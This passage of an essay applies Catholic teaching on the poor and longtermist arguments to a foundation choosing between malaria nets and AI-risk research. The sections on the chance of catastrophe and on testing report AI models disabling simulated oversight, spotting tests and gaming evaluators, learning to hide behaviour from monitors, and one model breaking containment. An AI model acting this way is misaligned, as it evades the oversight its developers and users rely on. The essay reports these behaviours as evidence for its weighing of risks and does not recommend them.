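"First" might also describe the order in which the trustees listen and look. On the standpoint reading, they should hear from poor people before they decide, and Leo teaches a moderate form of this in *Dilexi te*. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he writes that social justice requires looking at individuals and communities "starting with the most vulnerable" (paragraph 78). He also wants decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect, so that nobody is just told about a choice others have already made (paragraph 70).

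Either applicant could fail by not consulting the poor, whose answers might improve both proposals. Families in the malaria region might prefer a clinic or better drainage to nets. A mother might tell the policy staff that she worries officials will use AI to deny her benefits, a concern their own research could have missed.

A standpoint cannot determine how much weight to give one grant relative to the other. Two boards could hear the same families and divide the money differently, and a careless board could hold one meeting and then do what it had already planned. The trustees are also not bound to follow whatever they hear, and they would still have to use their own judgment if the families disagreed or asked for something useless.

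Listening to the poor makes the astronomical argument somewhat harder to defend. The trustees would have to explain to a mother that they left her children without nets to pursue a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, mostly for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist. She might accept that, but the trustees should not assume she would. Arthur is in a similar position when he has to justify himself to the ten patients.

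### Wilkinson's challenge

The drawbacks described so far apply to particular readings. Wilkinson tries to show that anyone who denies that helping the future could be better than helping the present must accept an unwelcome conclusion. He is arguing against people who reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, and who would reject it even if the future were certain to be enormous and easy to influence.

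One of Wilkinson's results uses an example with a few people. Ana is alive now. If society helps the present, Ana has a great life, and two future people, Ben and Clara, have okay lives. If society helps the future, Ana has an okay life, and two different future people, David and Eva, have great lives. The future people differ because large policies affect who is born. In the table, 1 is a great life, 0 is an okay life that is still worth living, and a dash means the person never exists. The last row is an imaginary outcome that he uses to compare the other two.

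| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Clara | David | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Help the future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Imaginary outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The argument has three steps:

1. Helping the future and the imaginary outcome each contain two great lives and one okay life. If it makes no difference who has which life, they are equally good. Wilkinson calls this principle Anonymity.
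2. The imaginary outcome contains the same people as helping the present. Ben is better off and nobody is worse off, so the imaginary outcome is better. This is a weak form of what economists call the Pareto principle.
3. Helping the future is as good as something better than helping the present. If "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next, as "at least as tall as" does, then helping the future is better.

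Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the three principles. Wilkinson expects critics to reject Anonymity, and offers another proof that replaces it with the weaker assumption that outcomes with the same number of people can be compared. Further results extend the argument to cases where the chance of improving the future is at most one in a thousand, and to cases where the future population is larger as well as happier.

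This does less damage to the option than it might seem to. Suppose that an okay life in the example is a poor one. Helping the present then leaves two people poor, while helping the future leaves one. Absolute precedence, a priority weight and a threshold all favour helping the future, provided that they apply to poor people whenever they live. Wilkinson's result is a problem for a trustee who gives priority only to today's poor and claims that this makes the world as a whole better. She would have to say that it matters in itself whether Ana or David has the great life, which is awkward for a Catholic who believes that everyone has equal dignity.

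She can avoid it by treating the priority as a rule about what the trustees should do. Wilkinson's results concern which outcome is better, and he says that longtermism as he defines it does not tell people what they ought to do. A father may feed his own daughter before a stranger's without thinking that the world is better if she is the one who eats. Curran makes a similar distinction about adding up claims, granting that the AI research might produce more good but denying that this makes it permissible. Wilkinson's results do not affect the standpoint reading, because it does not rank outcomes.

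The results also don't resolve the trustees' factual doubts. Wilkinson shows that some possible future would be good enough to justify pursuing a small chance of improving it, but he doesn't show that an actual AI grant offers such a chance. He himself advises critics to dispute the facts. Most of the lives in the astronomical argument come from comparing a populated future with an empty one, but even where Wilkinson extends his results to larger populations, he only compares one future population with another.

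### Whether justice and equality pull the other way

If the priority of the poor is a rule about action, a longtermist can still argue that the stakes are too high for the rule to hold. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) sets out an institutional version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument that very high stakes can create a duty to bring about better results. The argument has some force, because people do break ordinary rules in wars and natural disasters. But as Barrett and Schmidt note, someone who refuses to add small claims together can deny that a large number of people makes the stakes high.

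They then consider whether justice conflicts with longtermism. The two are in initial tension because people owe justice to someone, while the usual case for longtermism appeals to the amount of good in the world. It also seems wrong to worry about possible people in the far future when there are so many injustices now. They answer that the two aims often coincide. For instance, pandemics cause unjust suffering today and fall hardest on disadvantaged people, so preparing for them serves both aims. Just institutions may also do more for the long-term future, and unjust ones can last because those who benefit from them block reform.

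They also suggest that people may have a duty to promote justice wherever they can. If someone could end injustice in a distant country by pressing a button, she ought to press it, even if she owed nothing to anyone there. Such a duty could extend to future people, and there may be a great many of them. But it has strange results. Extinction would fulfil a duty to prevent injustice, just as it would fulfil a duty to see that nobody is poor. A duty to increase the total amount of justice would give people a reason to create as many justly treated people as possible.

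Appealing to equality gives the poor only limited protection. Many philosophers who think inequality is bad in itself hold that it makes a whole outcome worse. According to Barrett and Schmidt, on the plausible versions of this view, a large enough gain in total welfare can outweigh the inequality. The trustees would then face the same problem as with a priority weight. Other arguments for equality are more useful to them. For example, a small elite may be less likely to capture political institutions in a more equal society, which gives someone concerned about the long-term future a reason to care about poverty now.

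Barrett and Schmidt conclude that the conflicts between longtermism and political values are "less obvious upon closer inspection". That is convincing for laws and institutions, where one reform can serve several aims, but it is less help to trustees choosing between a box of nets and a researcher's salary. An appeal to justice would help the astronomical argument most in the case of extinction, but Barrett and Schmidt accept that a tension may remain there, because it is hard to see whom people would have treated unjustly if nobody came to exist.

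### Which readings forbid the argument

Three of the readings can forbid the astronomical argument. Absolute precedence forbids it whenever possible people compete with the poor. A threshold forbids using it to withhold what the foundation owes to people in basic need. A strict limit on adding up benefits across people forbids it altogether, and may also rule out the AI grant, because the grant gives each living person only a very small chance of benefiting. A priority weight only makes it harder for the argument to succeed, and the standpoint reading only requires the trustees to hear the poor before relying on it.

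Some Catholics would forbid the calculation itself. In *Cryptocurrency, Peter Singer, and Catholic Social Teaching*, published in The European Conservative, the commentator Dualta Roughneen describes reading *Dilexi te* on the same weekend as a book about Sam Bankman-Fried, the fraudster who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and claimed to be making money for good causes. Roughneen traces Bankman-Fried's outlook to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that affluent people must give away much of their wealth to prevent suffering and death from poverty. Roughneen objects that utilitarians look for solutions "devoid of human feeling", and he contrasts their approach with the Church's teaching on objective right and wrong.

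Roughneen offers only limited support to opponents of the AI grant, because he never discusses future populations and also criticises *Dilexi te* for giving Catholics little practical guidance. Another problem with his contrast is that Singer was calculating on behalf of the poor. Trustees who refused to compare costs and lives could not tell whether spending a million dollars on nets would save two children or 200.

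Of the five readings, a threshold combined with a standpoint fits the Church's texts best. Popes and bishops have repeatedly put basic needs ahead of things people can do without. They have also denied that the option excludes anyone, which counts against absolute precedence. Leo wants the poor heard as well as helped. Limits on adding claims together explain why a child's claim to a net is so hard to outweigh, but they depend on a disputed philosophical theory that no pope has taught.

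If the trustees adopt this combination, they may not use the future trillions to justify leaving people without the basic help that the foundation owes them, but they may count those trillions when deciding what to do with the rest of the money. This limits where they can use the astronomical argument but doesn't require them to reject it as false. How much money this leaves for AI research depends on the size of the foundation's share. A trustee who believes the foundation owes the whole million to people without nets will vote as she would under absolute precedence, and no text on the option refutes her belief.

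## Testing the case for AI risk work without the future billions

Even if the trustees adopt the threshold, the AI applicant may have a case that doesn't rely on trillions of future people. To find out, the trustees can remove every possible person from her argument and see whether it still supports the grant. A town council could test a proposed flood wall the same way. If a consultant has justified the wall mostly by the value of houses not yet built, the councillors can leave those houses out and ask whether the wall is worth its price to the families already living by the river.

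The trustees should exclude from the count only people who would never exist if humanity died out. A girl born in 2035 who dies in an AI catastrophe in 2045 still counts, because she will have existed and lost her life. Nobody knows how many people would be alive when a catastrophe came, but today's population of about 8.2 billion is a reasonable stand-in.

### The sum for people now living

The trustees multiply the AI grant's reduction in extinction risk by 8.2 billion to get the expected number of lives it saves. The grant matches the 200 lives saved by the nets if it reduces that risk by 200 divided by 8.2 billion, or about one in 41 million.

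If the AI grant reduces the risk by 10⁻⁹, as the running case assumes, it saves about 8 lives and fails the test. The same grant saved 100,000 lives when the sum included 10¹⁴ future people. The grant also fails at 10⁻⁸, the reduction that follows from Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, because it saves 82 lives. At 10⁻⁷ it saves 820, about four times as many as the nets, and passes.

These figures give every death equal weight, although the nets mostly save small children and extinction would kill people of all ages. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average victim of extinction would lose 40, the AI grant would have to reduce extinction risk by 1.5 times as much, about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, to match the nets in years of life saved.

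Trustees who accept a strict limit on adding up small benefits, like the one Curran defends, will reject this sum too, so the rest of the test is for trustees who are willing to add up such benefits.

### Giving the poor extra weight

Suppose the grant does cut the risk by 10⁻⁷, and the trustees multiply each life saved among the extremely poor by a weight, *w*. The nets save 200 poor people, which counts as 200*w*. If a tenth of the world is extremely poor, the AI grant saves 82 poor people and 738 others, which counts as 82*w* + 738. The nets win when

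200*w* > 82*w* + 738,

which simplifies to 118*w* > 738. So malaria prevention wins again once the weight exceeds about 6.3. Many people who care about the poor would accept a weight of that size, whereas hardly anyone would accept the weight of five trillion needed to offset 10²⁴ future lives.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved by the AI grant | Extremely poor people among them | Weight above which the nets win |
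|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 8 | 1 | None needed |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 410 | 41 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 820 | 82 | 6.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,640 | 164 | 41 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,050 | 205 | No weight is enough |

Giving extra weight to the poor can change the decision only if the AI grant cuts the risk by between about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Below that range, the bed nets are the better choice even without the extra weight. Above it, the AI grant saves more poor people than the nets do, so a higher weight only increases its advantage.

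The assumed share of a tenth is close to the World Bank's (2026) projection that 9.8 per cent of people will be living on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, adjusted for price differences between countries. With that share, the nets need a weight of about 6.2. The United Nations Development Programme uses a broader measure that includes hunger, missed schooling and lack of clean water. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people are in acute poverty by that measure, which raises the required weight to about 8.8.

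A much higher poverty line reverses the result. The World Bank's *WBG Poverty and Inequality Update Fall 2025* (2025) puts 3.7 billion people below $8.30 a day, a line more relevant to middle-income countries. About 370 of the 820 people saved by the AI grant would then be poor, and no single weight for the poor could make the nets the better choice. The same is true whenever the poor make up more than about 24 per cent of the people the grant saves. The Church's broad definition of poverty therefore helps the AI applicant here. A defender of the nets could reply that deeper poverty deserves a larger weight. With a weight of 10 for the extremely poor and 2 for people between the two lines, the nets score higher, at 2,000 to about 1,850.

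### The chance of an AI catastrophe

The reduction in risk is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of that chance the grant removes. Nobody has measured this reduction, so 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ are all assumptions.

People have at least tried to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reviewed the evidence on "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They give no probability, but report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible and others think even human extinction is possible. For loss of control to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave them the opportunity. Researchers have seen early signs in laboratories, such as models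 disabling simulated oversight, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February that AI systems could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause loss of control.

That judgement has become less reassuring. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that in July an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was far short of a permanent loss of control, but it happened outside a laboratory.

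Between May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median estimates for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median estimate is 1 per cent by 2050. If AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, it is 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100.

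Some people inside the industry give higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other estimates, from safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent to AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives 10 to 20 per cent but says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for the collapse of civilisation.

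Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran an even larger survey, asking 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of them within five years. But a loss of more than 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic even if nobody died, so the finding is little help in estimating deaths.

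The panel's medians are the most useful of these figures to the trustees because many people answered the same defined question, but they are still opinions about something that has never happened. The next table shows what four of the estimates imply if a million dollars removes one part in 100,000 of the risk. That rate is based on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that a billion dollars removes 1 per cent.

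| Estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Share of people killed | Expected lives saved by the AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for this century | 0.1% | All | 82 |
| Expert median to 2050, slow progress | 1% | 10% | 82 |
| Expert median to 2050, rapid progress | 5% | 10% | 410 |
| Hubinger, next ten years | 10% | All | 8,200 |

The AI grant beats the nets in the last two rows. If the applicant is only a tenth as effective, as in the running case, the grant beats them only in the last row, where the cut in risk is 10⁻⁷. Trustees who rely on that row are relying on one of the higher estimates of the danger and a guess about how far money can reduce it.

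### What the grant could change

The AI applicant's researchers would test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues found that such testing has become harder, because models now often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in how evaluators score them. This is a reason to fund better tests, but also to doubt that a given test will find the danger. Safety work can also make things worse, because training against unwanted behaviour can teach a model to hide it from monitors.

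Most AI safety measures are voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law, so her policy staff would have room to achieve something. However, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The staff could take credit only for restrictions that came sooner, or worked better, because of them.

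The trustees can still ask for results they can check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority and recommends tracking warning signs such as systems resisting shutdown or being able to copy themselves. If the applicant promised a test for one of these signs, the trustees could find out in two years whether companies were using it. They would not learn how much the test had lowered the risk of extinction, but they would know if the project had failed at an earlier step.

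### How the poor would fare in a smaller disaster

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but a smaller disaster might not harm them equally. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes 100 billion dollars of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

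No AI disaster has yet shown how the poor would fare, so the evidence comes from other shocks. In its March update on poverty, the World Bank (2026) estimated that extreme poverty in sub-Saharan Africa would return to its pre-Covid rate only in 2025, about five years after the pandemic began. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) says that conflict and rising living costs are among the things that push people into poverty, and a large AI disaster could bring both. If a cyberattack closed the ports that handle a country's imported grain, a salaried family could pay more for bread for a few months, but a family that already spends most of its income on food would eat less.

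However, the poorest people might escape some AI accidents. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but under 10 per cent do in many poorer countries. A faulty AI system can't disable a rural clinic that keeps its records on paper. The poorest would still face the higher prices or cuts in aid that followed an accident.

Low use of AI also makes the risk less fair. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems mainly benefit well-paid people in office jobs. A farm labourer who has never used AI gets little in return for the danger that its builders impose on her. Experts in the MIT and Queensland survey judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for reducing them. Someone who follows the option has reason to object to this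 arrangement even if the chance of disaster is low.

If a disaster fell more heavily on the poor, the trustees would have to raise the share of deaths they assign to the extremely poor. If that share were a quarter, the nets could not come out ahead at 820 lives, whatever weight the trustees used. The Covid figures concern income and don't show that the share would reach a quarter, but they suggest that a tenth is low for disasters that do their harm through hunger and lost earnings.

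### Riedener's Thomist argument

A Catholic may believe that human extinction would be terrible for reasons unrelated to how many people it affected. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Stefan Riedener (2021) draws such reasons from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose thought still shapes Catholic ethics. He argues that if humanity caused its own extinction before another form of intelligence had taken its place, this would be a grave moral failure in three respects.

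He begins with natural law. Aquinas held that God governs the universe by reason, and that people can learn part of God's plan from the inclinations he gave them. One of these is to have and raise children, so God intends the human species to continue. The duty to continue the species belongs to humanity as a whole, which is why a celibate monk does no wrong. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in this duty and permanently lose every other good that God meant people to pursue.

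Riedener then turns to pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin because a proud person claims powers that belong to God, such as power over life and death. If people died out because they could not control a technology they had built, they would have badly overestimated their own mastery. Riedener adds that they would have prevented perhaps "million billions" of lives. The argument still holds if the trustees leave out those lives, since causing eight billion deaths through overconfidence would still be a sin of pride.

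Riedener's last argument concerns the value of humanity. Aquinas believed that humans are the only bodily creatures able to know God, and that God made them in his image. On this view, a universe without them would lack a whole kind of goodness. Riedener contrasts this with utilitarianism, on which a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from one containing a single contented lizard. Because Aquinas sees a difference in kind, the loss does not depend on the size of the population.

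Riedener expects some Christians to reply that God would not let humanity die out. He answers that drivers who trust in God still check their brakes, and that the Bible contains more visions of a violent end than promises of an endless future. Others may object that nobody intends extinction, but Aquinas held people responsible for deaths they caused by failing to take due care. For example, a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a meeting on time does wrong even though he means no harm.

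The objection that matters most to the trustees is that Christians should help the needy close at hand before worrying about remote dangers. Riedener accepts that charity may favour those who are near. He replies that reducing extinction risk is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, rather than a form of charity. Nobody can make up for dangerous driving by giving to the poor, and in his view humanity can't make up for gambling with its survival that way either. He concludes that Christians have reason to reduce the risk even if this leaves considerably less for traditional charity.

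This conclusion goes too far for a foundation. Riedener asks what humanity as a whole ought to do, and says he is not asking what any individual ought to do. The people who build or release a dangerous AI system are like the speeding driver. The trustees are more like a bystander who could pay for a crossing guard. Paying would be a positive act, which they may weigh against other good uses of the money. The negative duty would apply to them more directly if the foundation owned shares in a company taking reckless risks.

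Riedener also classes support for the poor as benevolence, but Chrysostom and Ambrose thought it was a debt. If they are right, providing the nets is also a duty of justice, and the AI grant does not take precedence on the grounds that it serves a stricter kind of duty.

The argument also has a gap. Riedener sets aside cases in which another intelligence takes over, but some people who fear AI expect it to replace humanity. He leaves open whether the universe would then be worse or would contain "a more perfect form of reason". Most Catholics would probably reject the second possibility, but they would need a further argument about what machines are.

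His reasons still hold when we leave out possible people, but they don't determine how much the trustees should spend. If the trustees treated the loss of humanity as infinitely bad and multiplied it by 10⁻⁹, they would again have a calculation that justifies almost any sacrifice. Due care is a more moderate standard. A careful driver checks his brakes and keeps to the speed limit, but he doesn't spend his children's food money on a slightly safer car.

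### Green's reading of *Laudato Si'*

Brian Patrick Green (2015), in *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk*, finds support for this work in papal teaching. He notes that Francis is grateful for technology but warns in paragraph 104 of the encyclical that it has given the people who control it "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity". In paragraph 79, Francis quotes Benedict XVI's statement that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Green takes this to mean that preventing extinction is now official Church business. He adds that Catholics should join people outside the Church who are already working on these dangers, since Francis addressed everyone of good will.

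Green is right that protecting humanity from itself is a Catholic concern, and the quotation doesn't mention the number of people who might live later. An AI safety group could use it in a first letter to a bishop. But the quotation is about the Church's work in caring for nature, and Green extends Francis's argument when he lists AI among the threats to human survival. The words "above all" also don't put protecting humanity from itself ahead of helping the poor. In the same encyclical, Francis insists that today's poor cannot keep waiting, so he evidently did not think Catholics had to choose between the two concerns.

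The warning about dominance is more useful to the trustees because it applies to people alive today. A poor family has no say over a company whose systems could harm it, and closer government oversight might give the family some protection. The applicant's policy staff could pursue such oversight without mentioning extinction.

### Whether the option rules out the work

People who claim that the preferential option for the poor forbids AI risk work usually argue that such work neglects real people to serve imaginary ones. That objection no longer applies if the case for the work excludes possible future people. The case is then for protecting the 8.2 billion people alive today, about 811 million of whom are extremely poor by the World Bank's count.

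Even absolute precedence for the poor does not exclude such a proposal in principle. A trustee who counted only the extremely poor would still prefer the AI grant if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, because it would then save more than 200 of them in expectation. On present evidence, she would have good reason to doubt that any million-dollar grant achieves so much, but that doubt is about a particular grant, and better evidence could answer it.

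Someone who wants a complete ban therefore needs a further principle, such as a strict refusal to add up small chances. But that principle might also stop a Catholic hospital from vaccinating a whole city to save a few unknown people from a rare disease, if the money could save one known patient instead.

In the running case, trustees who decide by expected lives alone would still fund the nets, which are expected to save 200 lives, compared with 8 for the AI work. To change their minds without counting the future billions, the AI applicant would have to show that her million would cut a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction by at least one part in 41,000, or a 10 per cent risk by at least one part in 4.1 million.

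## Checking the judgement against Catholic teaching on AI

So far the trustees have applied the option to AI themselves. The pope and the Vatican have also applied Catholic teaching to AI, and the bishop who reads the foundation's reasons will expect the trustees to know what they said. The most authoritative text is *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026. A less authoritative Vatican document, which Pope Francis approved sixteen months earlier, discusses existential risk more directly. A third text, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), comes from the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office. The commission does not teach in the pope's name, so the trustees could not use its advice to settle a point that the other two texts leave open.

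### General AI and superintelligence

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence, in 2025. They wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and asked them to dedicate themselves to the subject. A bishops' adviser therefore has a reason to answer a letter from an AI safety group. Paragraph 4 lists "mitigating risks and preventing harm" among the tasks that AI creates, along with making sure that people use it for the common good. The paragraph does not oblige any foundation to fund such work, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that Catholics may not fund it.

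In paragraph 9 the Vatican distinguishes "narrow AI", which does a limited job such as translating or classifying images, from artificial general intelligence, a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It reports that some people think general AI could become a "superintelligence" that surpasses human abilities. Others fear that such developments, "even if hypothetical, could one day eclipse the human person", and still others welcome the prospect. The Vatican doesn't say who is right or estimate how likely any of this is. The AI applicant can quote the paragraph as evidence that the Church is aware of the idea of superintelligence, but not that the Church expects it.

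Catholics who worry about general AI may also be worried about idolatry. CAPP-USA's *Antiqua et Nova*, a commentary from an American Catholic organisation that promotes the Church's social teaching, connects talk of general AI with the Vatican's warning against looking to AI for meaning. According to CAPP-USA, people who raise AI above its place as a product of human intelligence risk creating an idol. A polite and harmless chatbot could become such an idol, and it would pass the applicant's tests for dangerous behaviour. An AI safety group and a diocese that want to issue a joint statement about superintelligence should first check that they are worried about the same danger.

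### Whether a machine that cannot think can be dangerous

The Vatican holds that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and includes moral sense, love and a desire for truth, whereas the word "intelligence" applied to a machine describes only how well it does certain tasks. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's, which the Vatican considers too narrow a standard.

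People who fear AI are worried about what it might do, and a system can do great damage without understanding anything. A driverless lorry with a faulty sensor doesn't have to think to kill a pedestrian. So a sceptical trustee can't rule out an AI takeover just on the ground that machines can't think. The Vatican writes in paragraph 3 that developers design AI to make some choices autonomously and to find solutions its programmers did not foresee, and that this raises fundamental questions about "human safety". It adds in paragraph 32 that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. If so, there is more reason to be careful about systems that act on their own, since they would have no conscience to stop them.

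The Vatican's account of intelligence also helps answer the question Riedener left open, whether the universe would be worse if another form of intelligence replaced humanity. The Vatican says that AI can do only a fraction of what the human mind can do, and that human intelligence finds its fullest purpose in knowing and loving God. A Catholic who accepts this can say that a universe with machines but no people would have lost what Aquinas thought made humans valuable. The argument is weaker against someone who expects future machines to have quite different minds, because most of what the Vatican says about AI concerns the systems that existed in 2025.

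The same teaching affects the astronomical sum. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives allows for conscious digital minds. The Vatican describes the human person as "essentially embodied" and contrasts people with AI partly because AI has no body. A trustee who follows this account would probably refuse to count digital minds as future people, even though the Vatican was not writing about population estimates. That would remove much of the highest estimate but not change the lowest, which counts only people living on Earth. So the trustees can't use the Church's view of machines to reject the astronomical argument.

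### What the Vatican wrote about existential risk

The note uses the phrase "existential risk" when discussing weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention, which the Vatican considers a cause for grave ethical concern. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) links the phrase to Francis, who wanted a ban on such weapons, but in the note the Vatican attributes it to some AI researchers. The Vatican reasons that machines able to kill precisely on their own are only a small step from machines capable of destruction on a huge scale. It reports the researchers' fear that these could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and endorses their concern, writing that "This danger demands serious attention."

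The Vatican bases its warning on an old Catholic objection to weapons that kill great numbers of innocent civilians, including children. Those civilians would be alive when the weapons were used. The Vatican does not count later generations in support of the warning, so the trustees can accept it even if they leave people who may never exist out of their calculation.

A campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons would fit the passage best. The AI applicant does not work on weapons, but she could argue that if the Vatican fears a weapon because it might kill on a vast scale without anyone deciding that it should, it should also fear a general AI system that escapes control. The comparison is fair for the harm but weaker for the evidence, because armies already have weapons that can select targets, whereas nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control.

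The Vatican says that existential risk deserves attention but calls the misuse of AI by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern. *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, an article published by the United States bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes the reason that AI's "future capabilities are unpredictable", but "humanity's past actions provide clear warnings". According to the article, the Vatican's note came out on 28 January 2025, the day after International Holocaust Remembrance Day, and refers to the atrocities of history as sufficient grounds for concern about how people might abuse AI.

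So the Vatican relies on what people have already done to one another, rather than on forecasts as the astronomical argument does. A longtermist could object that the past is a poor guide to dangers that have no precedent. Someone in 1930 who looked only at earlier wars would not have foreseen that a single bomb could destroy a city. The objection is sound, but the Vatican can accept it without changing its position, which is to attend to both kinds of danger but put misuse first. Trustees who adopted this ranking might ask the researchers to test whether a system would help a terrorist make a weapon before testing whether it would resist being switched off.

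The ranking depends partly on the Vatican's view that AI, like any tool, is "an extension of human power". If that is right, the main question is who controls it. Many AI safety researchers would reply that the comparison with tools fails when a system pursues aims nobody gave it. The Vatican's remark about machines making autonomous choices supports them to some extent. A Catholic can accept their point without holding the machine responsible for the harm, because the people who built and released it would still have to answer for what it did.

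### The option as a standard for judging AI

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026. According to the Vatican's official notice of its publication, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), that day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching. The date suggests a comparison between AI and the factory system. Leo XIII asked whether the people who worked beside steam engines received a just wage, not whether the engines were good or bad in themselves.

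In paragraph 14, Leo XIV treats the preferential option as a standard of discernment, the Catholic practice of working out what God asks of people in a particular situation. If a government were considering using AI to decide who receives a disability allowance, for example, an official applying this standard would begin with the applicant who can't read the form or afford a lawyer to appeal. The official might still approve the system if it treated that applicant more fairly than the overworked clerks it replaced did. In paragraph 78, Leo likewise says that justice starts with the most vulnerable. He doesn't put a number on this priority in either paragraph.

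Leo's guidance is for people who build, regulate and use AI, so a foundation deciding whether to fund research on AI risk has to extend his standard to a new question. The extension is reasonable, because paragraph 14 would make little sense if Catholics had to consider the poor when buying software but not when giving money away. Under this standard, the foundation would judge the AI applicant's work by what it would do for the poor and what they would lose if the foundation funded it, not by whether it is about poverty.

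In the more practical paragraphs 106 to 109, Leo argues for slower adoption of AI, open debate about the values built into it, and participation by the people it affects. An AI safety group will probably welcome slower adoption most, but slower adoption may not slow development. A government could make hospitals wait for careful trials before using a diagnostic system while companies kept training more powerful systems at full speed. A dangerous system might also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer had adopted it. Slower adoption would give displaced workers time to find other jobs and officials time to notice mistakes, but it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe only if it also slowed the companies down, perhaps by reducing their expected earnings.

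Delay can also hurt the poor. A village clinic without a doctor might use AI to read X-rays, and patients whose tuberculosis it would have detected could die during a long trial. Using Leo's standard, the trustees can ask whose needs the delay would protect and who would have to wait. They might then support delay for a system that cuts people's benefits but oppose it for the clinic.

Leo's call for open debate about values raises the questions of whose intentions an AI system follows and whether the people affected had any chance to object. AI safety researchers sometimes leave these questions to others. They use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue, so a well-aligned system could still do exactly what a dictator wanted. The applicant's policy staff could work on this by pressing companies to publish the rules they train their systems to obey.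 Her researchers could help by measuring dangers themselves, because people can't have an open debate about a danger that only the company has measured.

These paragraphs make the standpoint reading of the option harder to avoid, since Leo now applies it to AI as well as to poverty in general. They also give the AI applicant reasons for her work that don't depend on a forecast. A farm labourer should have some say over the systems that will set the price of her crops, even if the chance of human extinction is zero. But the trustees cannot infer from her right to a say how much to spend on securing it, and Leo does not compare the cost of public participation with the cost of mosquito nets.

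### The warning about necessary sacrifices

Leo ends his criticism of transhumanism (paragraphs 115 to 117) by warning of "necessary sacrifices" imposed on the most vulnerable. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and perhaps death. A transhumanist might, for instance, accept that risky experiments will injure some poor volunteers because later generations will live for centuries as a result. An opponent of the AI grant could say that longtermists make the same mistake when they let children go without nets for the sake of trillions of future people.

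In both ways of thinking, the promised future is so good that present losses seem acceptable. The astronomical argument can also make almost any sacrifice appear necessary. On the lowest population estimate, the AI grant would have been the better choice even if the nets had saved 50,000 children instead of 200, and on the higher estimates that number could be far larger. The calculation sets no limit on how much the poor can be made to give up. The two ways of thinking are also linked historically through Bostrom, who first set out the astronomical argument and co-founded an international association of transhumanists in 1998.

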